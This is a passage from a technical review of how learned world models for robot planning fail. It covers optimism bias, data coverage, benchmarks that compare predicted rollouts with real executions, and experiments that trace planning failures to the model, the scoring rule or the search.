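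Even at the greatest strength, more than half of the runs succeeded. An edit's effect on one system therefore can't be assumed to hold on another. *MiraBench* used a different robot, tasks and settings, so this result doesn't mean that it labelled its cases wrongly. When Xu and colleagues tested a real Franka arm with a cup, opening the hand early relative to the arm caused a failure in all 10 runs of one test at full strength. In simulation, the same family of edits caused 5 failures in 56. With the wrist tilted instead, the real arm succeeded in all 10 runs.

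Presuming failures instead of verifying them can account for most of a measured result. A perfect world model tested on the 1,680 LIBERO-Goal runs would correctly predict success for 1,196 of them. If the tester had presumed that every edited run fails, those correct predictions would count as errors, and the model would appear to have an optimism bias of 71%.

Wrong labels also harm training. Xu and colleagues trained one version of their model with all the edited runs labelled as failures, including 580 that had succeeded. On the failures used in training, this version looked better than the one trained with verified labels, with optimism of 10.3% against 16.9%. This was partly because it gave low values to everything, including successful actions, which averaged only 0.147 on a scale where success should be near 1. On new failures, its optimism was 57.9%, compared with 30.2% for the version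 with verified labels.

### Optimism and false alarms

Xu and colleagues' repair method, CureWM, fine-tunes a released model on the original data and the executed edits, both failed and successful, without changing its architecture. The comparison model received the same number of training steps on the original data only. Both models predict a value for each action sequence, and the test counts a value above 0.5 as a prediction of success.

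| LIBERO group | Model | Optimism | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Comparison | 79.6% | 31.0% | 0.495 |
| Goal | CureWM | 30.2% | 38.0% | 0.743 |
| Spatial | Comparison | 64.0% | 36.3% | 0.522 |
| Spatial | CureWM | 47.7% | 35.0% | 0.629 |
| Object | Comparison | 53.9% | 57.4% | 0.466 |
| Object | CureWM | 37.4% | 59.4% | 0.587 |
| LIBERO-10 | Comparison | 2.5% | 99.1% | 0.483 |
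| LIBERO-10 | CureWM | 2.5% | 99.4% | 0.493 |

Optimism is the share of failed runs for which the model predicts success, and false alarms are the share of successful runs for which it predicts failure. AUROC here is the probability that a random successful run gets a higher value than a random failed one.

On LIBERO-Goal, the only group that supplied edited runs for training, the repair greatly reduced optimism. It also raised false alarms from 31% to 38%, so part of the drop came from the model predicting failure more often in general. The higher AUROC shows that the model also got better at telling success from failure. The 30.2% comes from the best of four training runs, which averaged about 38%, with the worst at 43.0%.

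In the LIBERO-10 group, optimism was low only because the released model predicted failure almost everywhere, and the repair barely changed this. AUROC stayed close to chance, so a planner couldn't use either the released or the repaired model to choose between grasps.

The averages also hide large differences between types of failure. For weak grips, AUROC on LIBERO-Goal rose from 0.45 to 0.86. For shaking arms it did not improve (0.52 before, 0.51 after), and for tilted wrists, false alarms nearly doubled from 35.0% to 68.4%. Another limit is that only 53 of the 484 failures came from demonstrations outside the official training data. On those 53, optimism started lower and fell from 28.3% to 11.3%.

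On the real cup task, Xu and colleagues checked the automated score against the judgments of three raters, who watched the predicted videos without knowing which model had made them. Before the repair, 13 of 15 failing actions were success-like by the automated score, and a majority of the raters saw success in 8. After the repair, the counts were 6 and 0. The improvement therefore looks real, but the score overcounts successes. The raters didn't judge the model that produced the earlier count of 27 in 30, so it is still unknown how often people would see success in that model's predicted videos of failing actions.

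Better predictions do not necessarily improve control. In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, one version of the repair produced the largest gap between predicted values for original and modified actions. The same version cut the robot's success at opening a drawer from 28 of 30 attempts to 17. Longer training raised that to 26, but the gap shrank by about half.

### Is missing data the cause?

Hansen and Wang argue that hallucination is mainly a problem of data coverage, and that the model fails where its training data contains too few combinations of states and actions. Their experiments support this strongly for new tasks but much less for familiar ones.

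Hansen and Wang first rebalanced the existing data. The 20 tasks with the most footage supply 26% of the frames and the bottom 20 only 0.7%, so they continued training with every task sampled equally. Rollouts improved by 0.88 decibels over the original model, or about 18% less squared pixel error, and the shuffling ratio rose by 0.29. Some of this improvement could come from the extra training. A fairer comparison uses two versions with the same number of extra steps, which differ only in how the dynamics model's data were sampled. In that comparison, equal sampling accounts for 0.46 decibels, or about 10% less error, and for nearly all of the rise in the ratio.

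These gains are real but modest for a supposed main cause. But equal sampling is a crude intervention, since it can't add situations that the data never contained. It did not improve rollout quality on the 10 unseen tasks.

Adding data from those tasks had a far larger effect. Hansen and Wang collected 50 episodes per task in several ways and fine-tuned the model on each set. The table's rollout column gives the advantage, in decibels, over repeating the last frame. The planning score runs from 0 to 1, and random actions score 0.118.

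| Added data | Rollout quality | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| Zero actions | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen to trigger a warning signal | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All of these | +4.0 | 0.390 |

An improvement of 13 to 16 decibels is strong evidence that missing data caused the failures on new tasks. Most of the problem was in the encoder and decoder, since rollout quality stayed at −11.3 when Hansen and Wang updated only the dynamics model on the random-action data. An encoder and decoder trained by other developers on much more varied video also reproduced the unseen scenes well without fine-tuning. Poor data coverage is therefore a well-supported cause of perceptual hallucination.

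The planning scores are harder to explain by coverage alone. Adding data from zero and random actions made the predictions much better, but the plans were worse than with no new data. Hansen and Wang suggest that a task needs accuracy mainly in the narrow region that leads to its goal, which random actions seldom reach. Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning also updated the policy that starts the planner's search. That policy is trained to imitate recorded actions, so random data would have given the search a worse starting point. The scores are also based on only three episodes per task.

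The results on 10 familiar tasks fit the coverage explanation least well. Extra data from every source raised rollout quality on these tasks from 4.2 decibels to between 5.0 and 5.3, and the zero-action episodes raised it most. If the model had mainly lacked examples of different actions, those episodes should have helped least. More training on a small set of tasks probably explains much of the gain. In the earlier table, the number of training frames also predicted failure very poorly, although it is a crude measure because a thousand nearly identical frames add little. All the results come from one architecture at one size, so they can't show that data matter more than architecture.

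For action insensitivity, the relevant gap may be the narrower one suggested earlier, a lack of different actions from the same starting point. Xu and colleagues give a short proof of why this matters. Suppose each situation x in the training data appears with only one action, π(x). For any predictor f(x, a) that uses the action, define

h(x) = f(x, π(x))

The second predictor ignores the action but fits every training example as well as the first, so training on these data does not favor a model that uses the action. If the same situation appears twice, once with an action that succeeds and once with one that fails, a predictor that ignores the action must give both cases the same probability and can do no better than 50%. The proof shows only that a model can fit the original data without using the action. A real network may still learn to use it from related situations.

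Consistent with this argument, *AnyGoal* (2026) found that world models trained on expert behaviour responded less to changed actions in regions where the goal left the expert little choice. This is an association, and the paper notes that a weaker response need not mean a wrong prediction.

Xu and colleagues' matched comparison, mentioned earlier, comes closest to a direct test. They trained one model on edited demonstrations and another on fresh failures from the robot's own policy. Each set had 140 distinct failures, and both models received the same successful runs and the same amount of training. The average gap between the values for successful and failed actions was 0.124 with the edited demonstrations but 0.014 with the fresh failures, because the second model lowered its values for both. The sets also differed in the type and timing of their failures, so shared starting points may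 not fully explain the difference.

The repair depended on which failures the training data included. When Xu and colleagues removed all tilted-wrist runs from the added data, optimism on tilted-wrist failures fell from 83% to 75% in one test group but rose from 58% to 70% in the other. Without the early-release runs, optimism on early releases still fell by at least a third in both groups. The repair can therefore carry over to types of failure missing from the added data, but a team has to test each type to find out whether it does.

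## Comparisons of predicted rollouts with reference executions

A model can respond strongly to changed actions and still predict the wrong result. To check a prediction, researchers compare it over time with a reference execution that starts from the same scene on a real robot or in a trusted simulator.

### Same actions or same policy

A predicted rollout and its reference execution start from the same scene and use either the same actions or the same policy. In an open-loop comparison, researchers record the robot's actions in a real run, give them to the world model, and compare the predicted video with the real one. In a closed-loop comparison, the same policy chooses the actions in both runs, but it reacts to camera images in the reference execution and to the model's predicted images in the rollout, so the two action sequences can differ soon after the start.

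Suppose the real gripper closes just beside a cup and lifts nothing. In an open-loop comparison, the model receives the same actions, so the predicted cup should stay on the table. If it rises, the model has predicted the wrong result for those actions. In a closed-loop comparison, the policy chooses its actions in response to the model's predictions. After a few steps, the model might show the cup 2 cm further left, though nothing has touched it, and the policy might then reach for it there and lift it. The runs end differently because of that earlier error in the cup's position, but the predicted grasp may be correct for the actions the policy chose.

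Open-loop replay isolates the model's response to given actions. A closed-loop comparison tests the model as developers use it to evaluate policies, but it mixes the model's errors with the policy's reactions to them. *PiL-World* points out that most world models for evaluating robot actions focus on open-loop prediction, although deployed robots run closed loop. *WALL-SS* (2026) uses both tests on its video world model for robots. It replays fixed controls for up to 60 seconds, then runs the same policy separately in the model and on the physical robot from matched starting conditions.

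Chance affects both designs. A rim grip may hold in one real run and slip in the next, so a mismatch with a single reference run doesn't prove the model wrong. Repeating the reference runs shows how much they vary.

### Replaying recorded actions

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded actions open loop in seven world models. The 335 evaluation episodes total 9.7 hours. People remotely controlled an AgiBot G2 robot in 100 episodes and a two-armed YAM robot in 75, and used their own hands in another 100. A policy controlled the G2 in the remaining 60. The tasks were moving fruit, hanging towels, pouring coloured water, and opening and closing drawers.

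A human-operated episode lasts about two minutes and contains many attempts. Annotators divided each episode into segments, one per attempt, and marked the image that shows the result. About 40% of these segments are failures, such as empty grasps and spilled water. Only about 20% of segments in the G2 training set are failures, so a model that always predicts success should do worse in the evaluation than in training.

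Duan and colleagues score each prediction from 0 to 100 in four ways:

- Physical state correctness: a vision-language model, GPT-5.5, checks the predicted image at the end of each segment against statements that describe the real one, such as "the banana is on the table".
- Interaction spatial alignment: a program matches the arm and the handled object in the real video to the predicted video and measures how far they have shifted.
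- Key interaction area fidelity: this compares the appearance of the two videos only where the real arm and object are, so a well-drawn background earns nothing.
- Multi-view action coherence: this checks the arm's position from three cameras, for models that predict all three views.

Five of the models ran on the robots. This table gives their scores on the human-operated G2 episodes, for the first 30 seconds and for the whole episode.

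| Model | Physical state | Spatial alignment | Key area fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRASim | 55.6 → 42.1 | 54.0 → 37.6 | 38.0 → 25.5 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 → 38.3 | 57.1 → 29.4 | 40.5 → 23.5 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 → 38.0 | 54.0 → 18.1 | 44.4 → 25.2 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 → 33.4 | 67.4 → 25.3 | 41.4 → 21.1 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 → 60.3 | 81.4 → 73.5 | 67.6 → 56.2 |

The other two models, JointControlVideo and OSCAR, predict human hands, and so does Cosmos 3 in a separate test without extra training.

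Every score falls over the longer run, though at different rates. GE-Sim 2.0 leads throughout. Duan and colleagues hypothesize that receiving actions as maps drawn onto the camera image helps it place the arm, but they caution that the models also differ in architecture, memory and earlier training. GE-Sim 2.0 had already trained on a robot closely related to the G2, and its lead over the next best model was about 20 points on the G2 but only about 7 on the YAM robot.

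The physical state score gives credit for objects that stay still, so it is not a share of correct outcomes. Suppose the real robot moves an apple into a basket while a banana and an orange stay on the table. A prediction in which nothing moves satisfies two of the three statements and scores 67. If the real grasp fails and all the fruit stays on the table, the same prediction scores 100. A score of 50 could therefore include a lot of credit for objects the robot never touched. A still-image baseline, like the one Hansen and Wang used, would show how much credit comes from predicting no movement.

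The automated judge also appears lenient. As a test, Duan and colleagues replaced each of 40 result images with the result of the previous attempt, which contradicted the statement being checked. A perfect judge would have rejected every statement, but the score fell by only 67.9% on average. This suggests the judge accepted about a third of the false statements. Its instructions for the fruit task are to reject a statement only for a clear contradiction. The scores are still useful for ranking predictions. When 119 people compared 128 pairs of predictions, their choices agreed with the four metrics 88% to 93% of the time.

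### The arm and the handled object

The spatial alignment score averages results for the arm and the object, which differ widely. In the first 30 seconds of the human-operated G2 episodes, IRASim scored 78.8 for the arm and 29.1 for the object, while Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 and 45.4. Duan and colleagues found that the arm scored higher than the object for every model, robot and source of actions. A plausible reason is that the actions largely determine where the arm goes, whereas the object's path also depends on contact, weight and friction.

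Part of the gap probably comes from the metric. The program divides images into small patches and lowers the score of a match when few patches support it. Under the published formula, an object that covers only four patches scores below 8 even if the prediction is perfect, and it needs about nine patches to reach the maximum score. The effect appears in one control example, where the main camera's image was identical to the reference but spatial alignment was only 69.9. The arm scored 100, so the object must have scored about 40.

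This can't explain the whole gap. Even with a perfect arm score, GE-Sim 2.0's average of 81.4 requires an object score of at least about 63, so much better scores than IRASim's 29.1 are possible on the same objects. Still, people building a catalogue should not treat the difference between arm and object scores as the size of the physical error. Dividing each object score by the score of a perfect prediction for that object would make the comparison fairer.

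Individual cases confirm that a prediction can match the arm's motion but not the physical result, or the reverse. In one drawer task, the predicted arm stayed close to the real one, with a spatial score of 80.8, but the prediction left open a drawer that the real robot had closed, and the physical state score was 0. In a towel task, the prediction correctly ended with the gripper holding the yellow towel, but the arm and towel took a very different path from the real ones, and the spatial score was 9.7.

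A catalogue can therefore list "right arm motion, wrong physical result" as a class with recorded instances. Its rate hasn't been reported, because the published results are average scores, not counts of affected segments. The results also don't separate failed segments from successful ones, so they give no rate for optimism bias. Anyone with the released data and the models' predictions could calculate both rates.

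### Why matching success rates are not enough

Many paired studies compare only how often a policy succeeds. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) took recorded actions from six policies in 90 matched real sessions each and replayed them in a world model. The predicted and real success rates correlated at 0.983. A developer can use the predicted rates to choose the best of the six policies. But the correlation rests on six pairs of averages, and it doesn't show whether the model failed in the same sessions as the robot, or in the same way.

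Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. *DreamTrue* (2026) tested a world model on 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty. The model overestimated success by only 0.42 percentage points on average, but its typical error on a single combination was 7.08 points. *Inertial Video World Models* (2026) prevents this cancellation between tasks by measuring the size of the error within each task before averaging. Its real success rates come from separate trials, so it draws conclusions only about whole policies, not individual runs.

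Even within one task, similar success totals can hide many changes in individual outcomes. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), which tests policies rather than world models, changed the camera view partway through a task. One policy's overall success barely changed, but 66 cases went from success to failure and 67 went from failure to success.

Comparing each predicted rollout with its own reference execution is a stricter test. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for judging robot behaviour, uses the term "outcome preservation" when a generated rollout ends in the same success or failure as the real execution would. *GigaWorld-1* also assesses the video. Annotators give 3 points for a correct outcome with faithful motion, 2 for a correct outcome with visible flaws, 1 for a wrong outcome in a stable video, and 0 when both the outcome and the video are wrong. A low score doesn't show what went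 wrong, such as whether the predicted robot missed the cup or reached for the saucer.

### Comparing how, where and when policies fail

*WorldFailBench* compares three features of closed-loop failures. The failure reason is either a planning error, such as choosing the wrong object or skipping a step, or an execution error, such as missing a grasp or dropping the object. The failure stage is the step at which the task fails. A failure boundary is a small change to the scene that sharply changes the policy's success rate.

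For reasons and stages, the benchmark has 50 reference runs for each combination of task and policy:

| Reference environment | Tasks | Policies per task | Reference runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, simulated single arm | 10 | 3 | 1,500 |
| RoboTwin, simulated pair of arms | 20 | 5 | 5,000 |
| G1, real humanoid robot | 2 | 4 | 400 |

Each reference run has a matching predicted rollout in every world model tested, seven on RoboTwin and six on the other two. The model receives the first image, the robot's starting position and the instruction. On RoboTwin, two of the models also receive the first few recorded actions. After that, the policy sees only predicted images.

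Let p be the share of all runs that end in a planning failure and e the share that end in an execution failure. For one task and policy, the failure-type frequency error is

½ × (|p_ref − p_model| + |e_ref − e_model|)

The failure-stage error adds up the differences over all stages s, where f(s) is the share of all runs that fail at that stage:

Σ |f_ref(s) − f_model(s)|

It ranges from 0 to 2. Because one formula averages and the other adds, their values can't be compared directly.

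For boundaries, let Δ be the change in success rate between two similar scenes. The boundary gap error is the average, over all pairs of scenes, of

|Δ_ref − Δ_model|

For example, suppose a policy tries to move a cup 50 times in each environment:

| Result | Reference | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 30 | 30 |
| Planning failure | 5 | 15 |
| Execution failure | 15 | 5 |

Both success rates are 60%, but the type error is ½ × (|0.10 − 0.30| + |0.30 − 0.10|) = 0.20, or 20 percentage points. If the reference has 15 failures at the grasp and 5 at placement, and the model predicts the reverse, the stage error is 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40. If moving the cup 4 cm cuts real success from 90% to 40% but predicted success only from 60% to 50%, the gap error for that pair is 40 percentage points.

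The type error can be the same for a model that shows the wrong kind of failure and a model that shows no failures. In the example, a model that shows success in all 50 runs also scores ½ × (0.10 + 0.30) = 0.20. Reporting the share of planning failures among only the failed runs would help to tell these cases apart.

### How annotators label a failure

Two vision-language models first judged whether each video showed success. They agreed on 90.1% of videos, and an expert decided the rest. In a random sample of the videos the models agreed on, humans gave the same answer 97% of the time. For simulated reference runs, the simulator's success rule determined the outcome.

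Two experts then label the reason and stage of every confirmed failure, and a third settles disagreements. If several things go wrong, the reason is the earliest primary cause that the video clearly supports, and the stage is the earliest event that prevented completion. For example, if the gripper closes beside the cup and then moves to the target empty, the experts label this an execution failure at the grasp, even though the cup is also missing from its target at the end. The first two experts agreed on 92% of labels before the third stepped in, although agreement alone can't show that they identified the correct cause.

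A failure labelled "indeterminate" counts in the total number of runs but not in p or e. If half of a model's failures are too blurred to classify, its planning and execution rates will look low even though it predicts many failures. A report should therefore give the indeterminate share for the model and the reference side by side.

Predicted rollouts and reference executions are also judged differently. In a check of simulated reference videos, video labels matched the simulator's rule 99.8% of the time, but those videos don't contain the distortions found in generated ones. In *RoboWorld* (2026), objects sometimes fell apart or changed shape once a predicted robot touched them, and the automated judge scored about 100 generated rollouts roughly one point higher than humans did. A similar scoring error in *WorldFailBench* would change the model's success rate but not the reference rate,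 so the human check of generated videos matters.

### What the closed-loop comparison found

On RoboTwin, the researchers also ran the same policies a second time in the simulator. The last column shows how much the two sets of reference runs differ.

| Measure on RoboTwin | Seven world models | Reference repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Failure-type frequency error | 15.9 to 33.5 points | 6.1 points |
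| Failure-stage error | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Correlation of success rates across policies | −0.31 to 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Correlation of stage failures across policies | −0.12 to 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Boundary gap error | 45.9 to 71.9 points | 0.5 to 2.0 points |

The models' errors are far larger than chance variation between reference runs. The stage correlations are close to zero, so the predicted rollouts give almost no indication of whether one policy fails at the grasp more often than another in the simulator.

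In a task that involves sorting blocks by size, 66% of one policy's reference runs failed while grasping the small block and 16% failed while placing a block. DreamDojo predicted 6% and 46%. For all five policies, its rollouts shifted the main problem from grasping to placement, so an engineer who relied on them would work on the wrong skill. Another model, BWM, matched the 66% exactly for the same policy.

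*WorldFailBench* concludes that agreement on success rates does not guarantee agreement on failures. The worked example proves that success rates can agree when failures do not. The experimental evidence comes mainly from one model, DW05, which had a success-rate correlation of 0.60 and a stage correlation of 0.05. The other six models had success-rate correlations of 0.26 or lower, so they were poor at predicting success. A stronger test would apply the same failure labels to a model with near-perfect success-rate agreement.

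On LIBERO, the models often overpredicted failure. In a task with a can of soup, the three policies failed to grasp the can in 18%, 36% and 26% of reference runs, while DreamDojo predicted failure at that step in 98% to 100% of rollouts. All the models had received further training on expert data, so training mostly on successes doesn't always make a model predict success. The policy may fail more often because the predicted images are slightly wrong. Replaying the reference actions in the same model would test this. If the predicted grasp then succeeds, the policy's reaction to the images is the likelier cause.

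Results on the real G1 robot depended on the task. For A2World, the stage correlation was 0.47 for sweeping trash and 0.05 for collecting clothes. Type errors ranged from 9.2 to 23.6 points across models, but without a second set of real runs, it is unclear how much of that is chance.

### Small changes to the scene

To find boundaries, the researchers moved, turned or resized one object in steps and ran the policy ten times at each step. They selected neighbouring scenes whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points and fixed a list of 60 pairs for each simulator. They then measured the reference rates again with new random seeds, because some of the differences in the first round could have been luck.

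In one RoboTwin pair, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut the policy's real success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 percentage points. Across all models and pairs, 400 of 420 predicted changes (95.2%) were smaller than the real ones. The 420 results are not independent, because all seven models were tested on the same 60 pairs.

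The figure also depends on how the researchers chose the pairs. They looked for large real changes, and no model can overstate a fall from 100% to 0%, so almost any inaccurate model would understate most of these changes. The result is good evidence that the models miss sharp boundaries, but it can't show whether they also predict boundaries where the policy is stable. Testing that would require pairs of scenes with little or no real change.

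A model that always predicts the same success rate is a useful baseline because its gap error would equal the average size of the real changes. On LIBERO, two models never predicted the correct direction of change when an object moved, and both had a gap error of 52.8 points, as would be expected if they barely responded to the object's position.

### Failures outside the tasks and labels

Both benchmarks can detect a failure only if their tasks can elicit it and their labels can describe it. For the fruit task, Duan and colleagues instruct the program that writes the statements to describe only the fruit, not the basket or the gripper. The visual scores cover the arm and the handled objects. If the real arm knocks over a glass at the edge of the table but the predicted arm passes through it, all four scores could stay high.

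*WorldFailBench* names only two failure types, so a cup crushed by too much force and a cup dropped from too little both count as execution failures. A run that delivers the cup but breaks a plate counts as a success if the simulator's rule covers only the cup. The boundary tests change position, orientation and size, so they would miss a policy that fails when the lights dim, even with more runs.

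Cases that fit no label can reveal new classes of failure if a catalogue's compilers keep them. *GigaWorld-1* removed rollouts whose outcomes were still ambiguous after human review. This makes success rates cleaner but may discard the first example of an unfamiliar failure. Compilers could instead keep each ambiguous rollout and its reference video in a separate file, with a plain description of how the two differ, and review these pairs before finalizing the next set of labels.

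The benchmarks are also limited because neither includes a planner. The replayed actions come from people or a trained policy, and the closed-loop runs use only trained policies. Neither benchmark therefore measures how often a planner's search would choose actions whose outcomes the model predicts wrongly.

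## Experiments with the planner in the loop

Prediction errors often leave the planner's choice unchanged, as in the earlier example of the three grasps. To find out whether an error causes a planning failure, researchers run the planner, execute the plans it chooses, then change one part of the system and see whether the failures stop. The fault may lie in the world model, the scoring rule or the search.

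### The ball that passed through a cup

In an early case, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021, *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*) trained models of five simulated bodies and planned with the cross-entropy method. One task was to swing a ball on a string into a cup. The planner often found a motion for which the model predicted that the ball would pass through the bottom of the cup. The model did predict collisions between ball and cup when given fixed action sequences, so an open-loop replay would not have revealed the fault.

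Lutter and colleagues also ran the same planner with the simulator in place of the learned model. The planner often overestimated the reward it would receive with the learned models but rarely did with the simulator, so its settings alone can't explain the overestimates. The comparison may slightly favour the simulator, because the researchers had tuned those settings for it.

A model's average prediction error was a poor indicator of how well it would plan. In the cup task, planning earned a high reward only with a coarse time step, even though the squared error was about ten times that with finer steps. The paper's explanation is that the model doesn't need to predict the ball's exact path after a bounce, as long as it keeps the ball from passing through the cup.

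### Errors that reach the decision

Trained models differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't show which errors matter. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) instead built models whose errors they could control. In their 8 × 8 grid world, an agent has 60 steps to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six are relevant to the task: the agent's position, the key's position, whether the agent carries the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe a colour, a blinking light and two moving distractors. Each model applies the true rules and then adds random noise to the relevant numbers, the irrelevant ones or both.

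The planner tries every sequence of four moves and scores the predicted states with an exact table of values, so only the world model varies.

| Noise in the model | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| Irrelevant numbers only | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| Mostly relevant numbers | 0.152 | 0.23 | 37% |

Decision-relevant prediction error is the average, over many starting states and action sequences, of

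(1/H) Σₜ Σⱼ wⱼ (ŝₜⱼ − sₜⱼ)²

Here ŝₜⱼ is the predicted value of number j at step t, sₜⱼ is its true value, and H is 10 steps. The weight wⱼ reflects how much the best achievable reward changes when only number j changes, so it is zero for the colour and the distractors. The total error weights all 12 numbers equally. Across 48 noise settings, the rank correlation with success was −0.98 for decision-relevant error and −0.32 for total error.

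Part of this result follows from the design. The planner uses only the six relevant numbers, so noise on the others cannot change its choice. If a robot instead scores plans by comparing latent states with a goal image, the score may depend on the background as well as the cup, and an error about the background could then change the plan.

A second task is more informative. The colour now decides which of two cells is the goal, and the other cell is a hazard that ends the episode. Wang, Fan and Huang compared a model with noise on the colour to one with the same noise on the blinking light. Both had succeeded in 97% of episodes of the original task. In the new task, with a planner that looks one step ahead, the blinking-light model still succeeded in 97% of episodes, but the colour model succeeded in only 82%, although its total error was slightly lower (0.310 against 0.333).

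The 82% success rate is 197 successes in 240 episodes. The agent entered the hazard in 35 episodes and ran out of time in 8. The hazard entries are strong evidence that a prediction error caused the failures, because the two models differed only in which number was noisy. The timeouts are weaker evidence, because the blinking-light model also failed in about 3% of episodes, or about 7 in 240, so most of the timeouts may have had another cause.

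Decision-relevant error worked much less well as a measure on seven neural networks trained from data. The network with the lowest error (0.011) learned only the relevant numbers, but it succeeded in 4% of episodes. The most successful network had an error of 0.043 and succeeded in 79% of episodes. Its training gave extra weight to key pickups and door openings.

Another network had a small average error for every number but failed to predict the result of picking up the key. It had learned from random moves, which rarely include a pickup. At the moment of pickup, it predicted 0.19 for "carrying the key", and anything below 0.5 counts as no. In its predictions the door never opened, and the agent never reached the goal. For a robot arm, the equivalent event might be the gripper closing. Averages can hide errors at such events, so a catalogue entry should report those errors separately.

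Users also have to know in advance which parts of the state matter. When Wang, Fan and Huang estimated the weights from data, about 40% of the weight fell on irrelevant numbers, and the measure did no better than total error. In the original task, wrongly counting colour as relevant weakened the correlation from −0.98 to −0.45.

### Scoring a state the robot never reaches

Planners usually score a plan by its final predicted state. If a planner predicts ten steps but executes only two before replanning, the robot never reaches that state by that plan. Suppose one plan moves the gripper towards the cup at once, while another waits for two steps and then moves faster. Both end at the cup, so they get the same score. If the planner picks the one that waits, the robot stands still for two steps, replans and may wait again. The low success rate then looks like a model failure, even though every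 prediction was correct.

*Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, by Vesessook and Yang, examines this mismatch in LeWorldModel-type models. Scoring the state at the end of the executed part of the plan repaired two tasks: PushT, in which a pusher moves a T-shaped block to a target pose, and TwoRoom, in which an agent crosses between rooms through a door. A running cost, which adds up scores along the whole rollout, substantially repaired a broader set of standard tasks. Because these repairs changed only the scoring, they are good evidence that the models were already usable.

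Rescoring did not fix the planner's failures on a harder version of TwoRoom with a distant door, where the obvious route misleads the planner. The best latent score reached 26.5%, while a system that steered through intermediate waypoints reached 78.8% to 92.7%. Using waypoints changes more than just the scoring rule, so this comparison doesn't show which part of the original planner was at fault.

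Better prediction may not fix a bad distance measure either. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) proves that two models can both predict perfectly and still rank two goals differently by distance. The same argument applies to two outcomes and one goal. Suppose grasp A ends 1 unit from the goal along the first latent axis and grasp B ends 2 units away along the second, so A looks better. A second model that stores the first coordinate multiplied by 3 predicts just as exactly, but it places A 3 units from the goal, so B looks better.

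*World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026) offers a test that a catalogue could use for this class. The scoring rule causes the failure if the latent state contains the information the task needs, the rule ranks candidates poorly, and replacing or restricting the rule improves control with the model, test episodes and controller unchanged.

### Missed grasps predicted as successful

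Sommer and Schilling also recorded a failure that did come from the model. Their planner, RP1, is a neural network that learns to improve plans by practising inside a fixed world model. It needs 9 predicted rollouts per decision, compared with 9,000 for the cross-entropy method, but it can also learn to exploit the model's errors as it practises. They tested it on OGBench Cube, in which a simulated arm moves a cube to a goal position. In failed episodes with LeWorldModel, the gripper missed the cube, but the model had predicted that the cube would attach to the arm.

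The researchers then collected rollouts from the trained planner, both successful and failed, trained the world model further on them, and retrained the planner. An arm that never moves succeeds in 56% of these episodes, so the adjusted score in the table is the share of the possible improvement over that baseline that the planner achieved.

| World model | Success before | Success after | Adjusted before | Adjusted after |
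|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4 | 88.6 |
| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6 | 84.8 |

The failure rate fell by about a third with LeWorldModel and by more than half with PLDM. These failures came from actions the planner chose, unlike the altered demonstrations that Xu and colleagues used. They are therefore direct evidence that a planner can find and use false successes, at least in simulation.

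The evidence for the cause is less complete. Sommer and Schilling report that the false grasps became much rarer with LeWorldModel, but they give no count before or after. They also retrained the model and the planner, so some of the gain may have come from the planner's extra training. The table reports the better of two rounds, chosen on separate validation tasks. A catalogue can list the false grasp as a failure with recorded instances, but its rate is unknown and its share of the task failures is only inferred.

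### Swapping one component at a time

These experiments suggest a general procedure for finding the part at fault:

1. Fix the starting scenes, goals, planning horizon, search budget and replanning interval. Run the unchanged system with several random seeds to see how much success varies by chance.
2. Replace the world model with a trusted simulator. Encode the simulated final image, so that the scoring rule receives the same kind of input as before.
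3. Restore the learned model and replace only the scoring rule, for example with an estimate of how many steps remain.
4. Restore the scoring rule and replace only the search, for example by drawing more samples or adding a plan that is known to work.
5. Compare each version with the unchanged system on the same episodes. Count both the failures it repaired and the new ones it caused.

Gao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *IMWM*, ran the simulator swap on LeWorldModel with 600 episodes per task. On OGBench Cube, success rose from 66.2% to 76.8%, so perfect prediction removed about a third of the failures. On Two-Room, success fell from 87.7% to 85.5%, so there was no net reduction in failures.

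*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) changed only the scoring rule, also on TwoRoom but with goals 100 steps away. The original rule, latent distance, stops growing at long range and then shrinks slightly, so moving away from the goal can improve the score. Singh replaced it with a small network trained to estimate how many steps separate two images, and success rose from 13 of 50 episodes to 49. The network's estimate was about 24% higher for a path through the dividing wall than for one of the same straight-line length within a room, whereas latent distance was 4% lower.

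*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the search by quadrupling the number of candidate plans. With the model DINO-WM, successes on PushT rose from 62 to 70 of 96. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door, the larger search found plans with better predicted scores in 108 of 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43. With a second model, JEPA-WM, Metaworld successes rose from 27 to 34, a change small enough to be chance.

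The fault can also lie outside all three components. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) gave a planner the true simulator and scored candidate plans by the true distance of the hand and objects from the target. The planner, which looked five steps ahead, succeeded in 92% of episodes when the target was five steps away, but in 41% when it was twenty steps away. With the learned model, it succeeded in 40% at twenty steps, so improving the model would have helped very little.

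A short rollout can't show whether a detour, such as moving the gripper into position before a grasp, will later help reach the goal. In a separate test with distant goals, the planner succeeded 30% of the time with short rollouts and replanning, and 47% of the time when the rollouts were long enough to reach the goal. The planning horizon therefore belongs in the conditions field of a catalogue entry.

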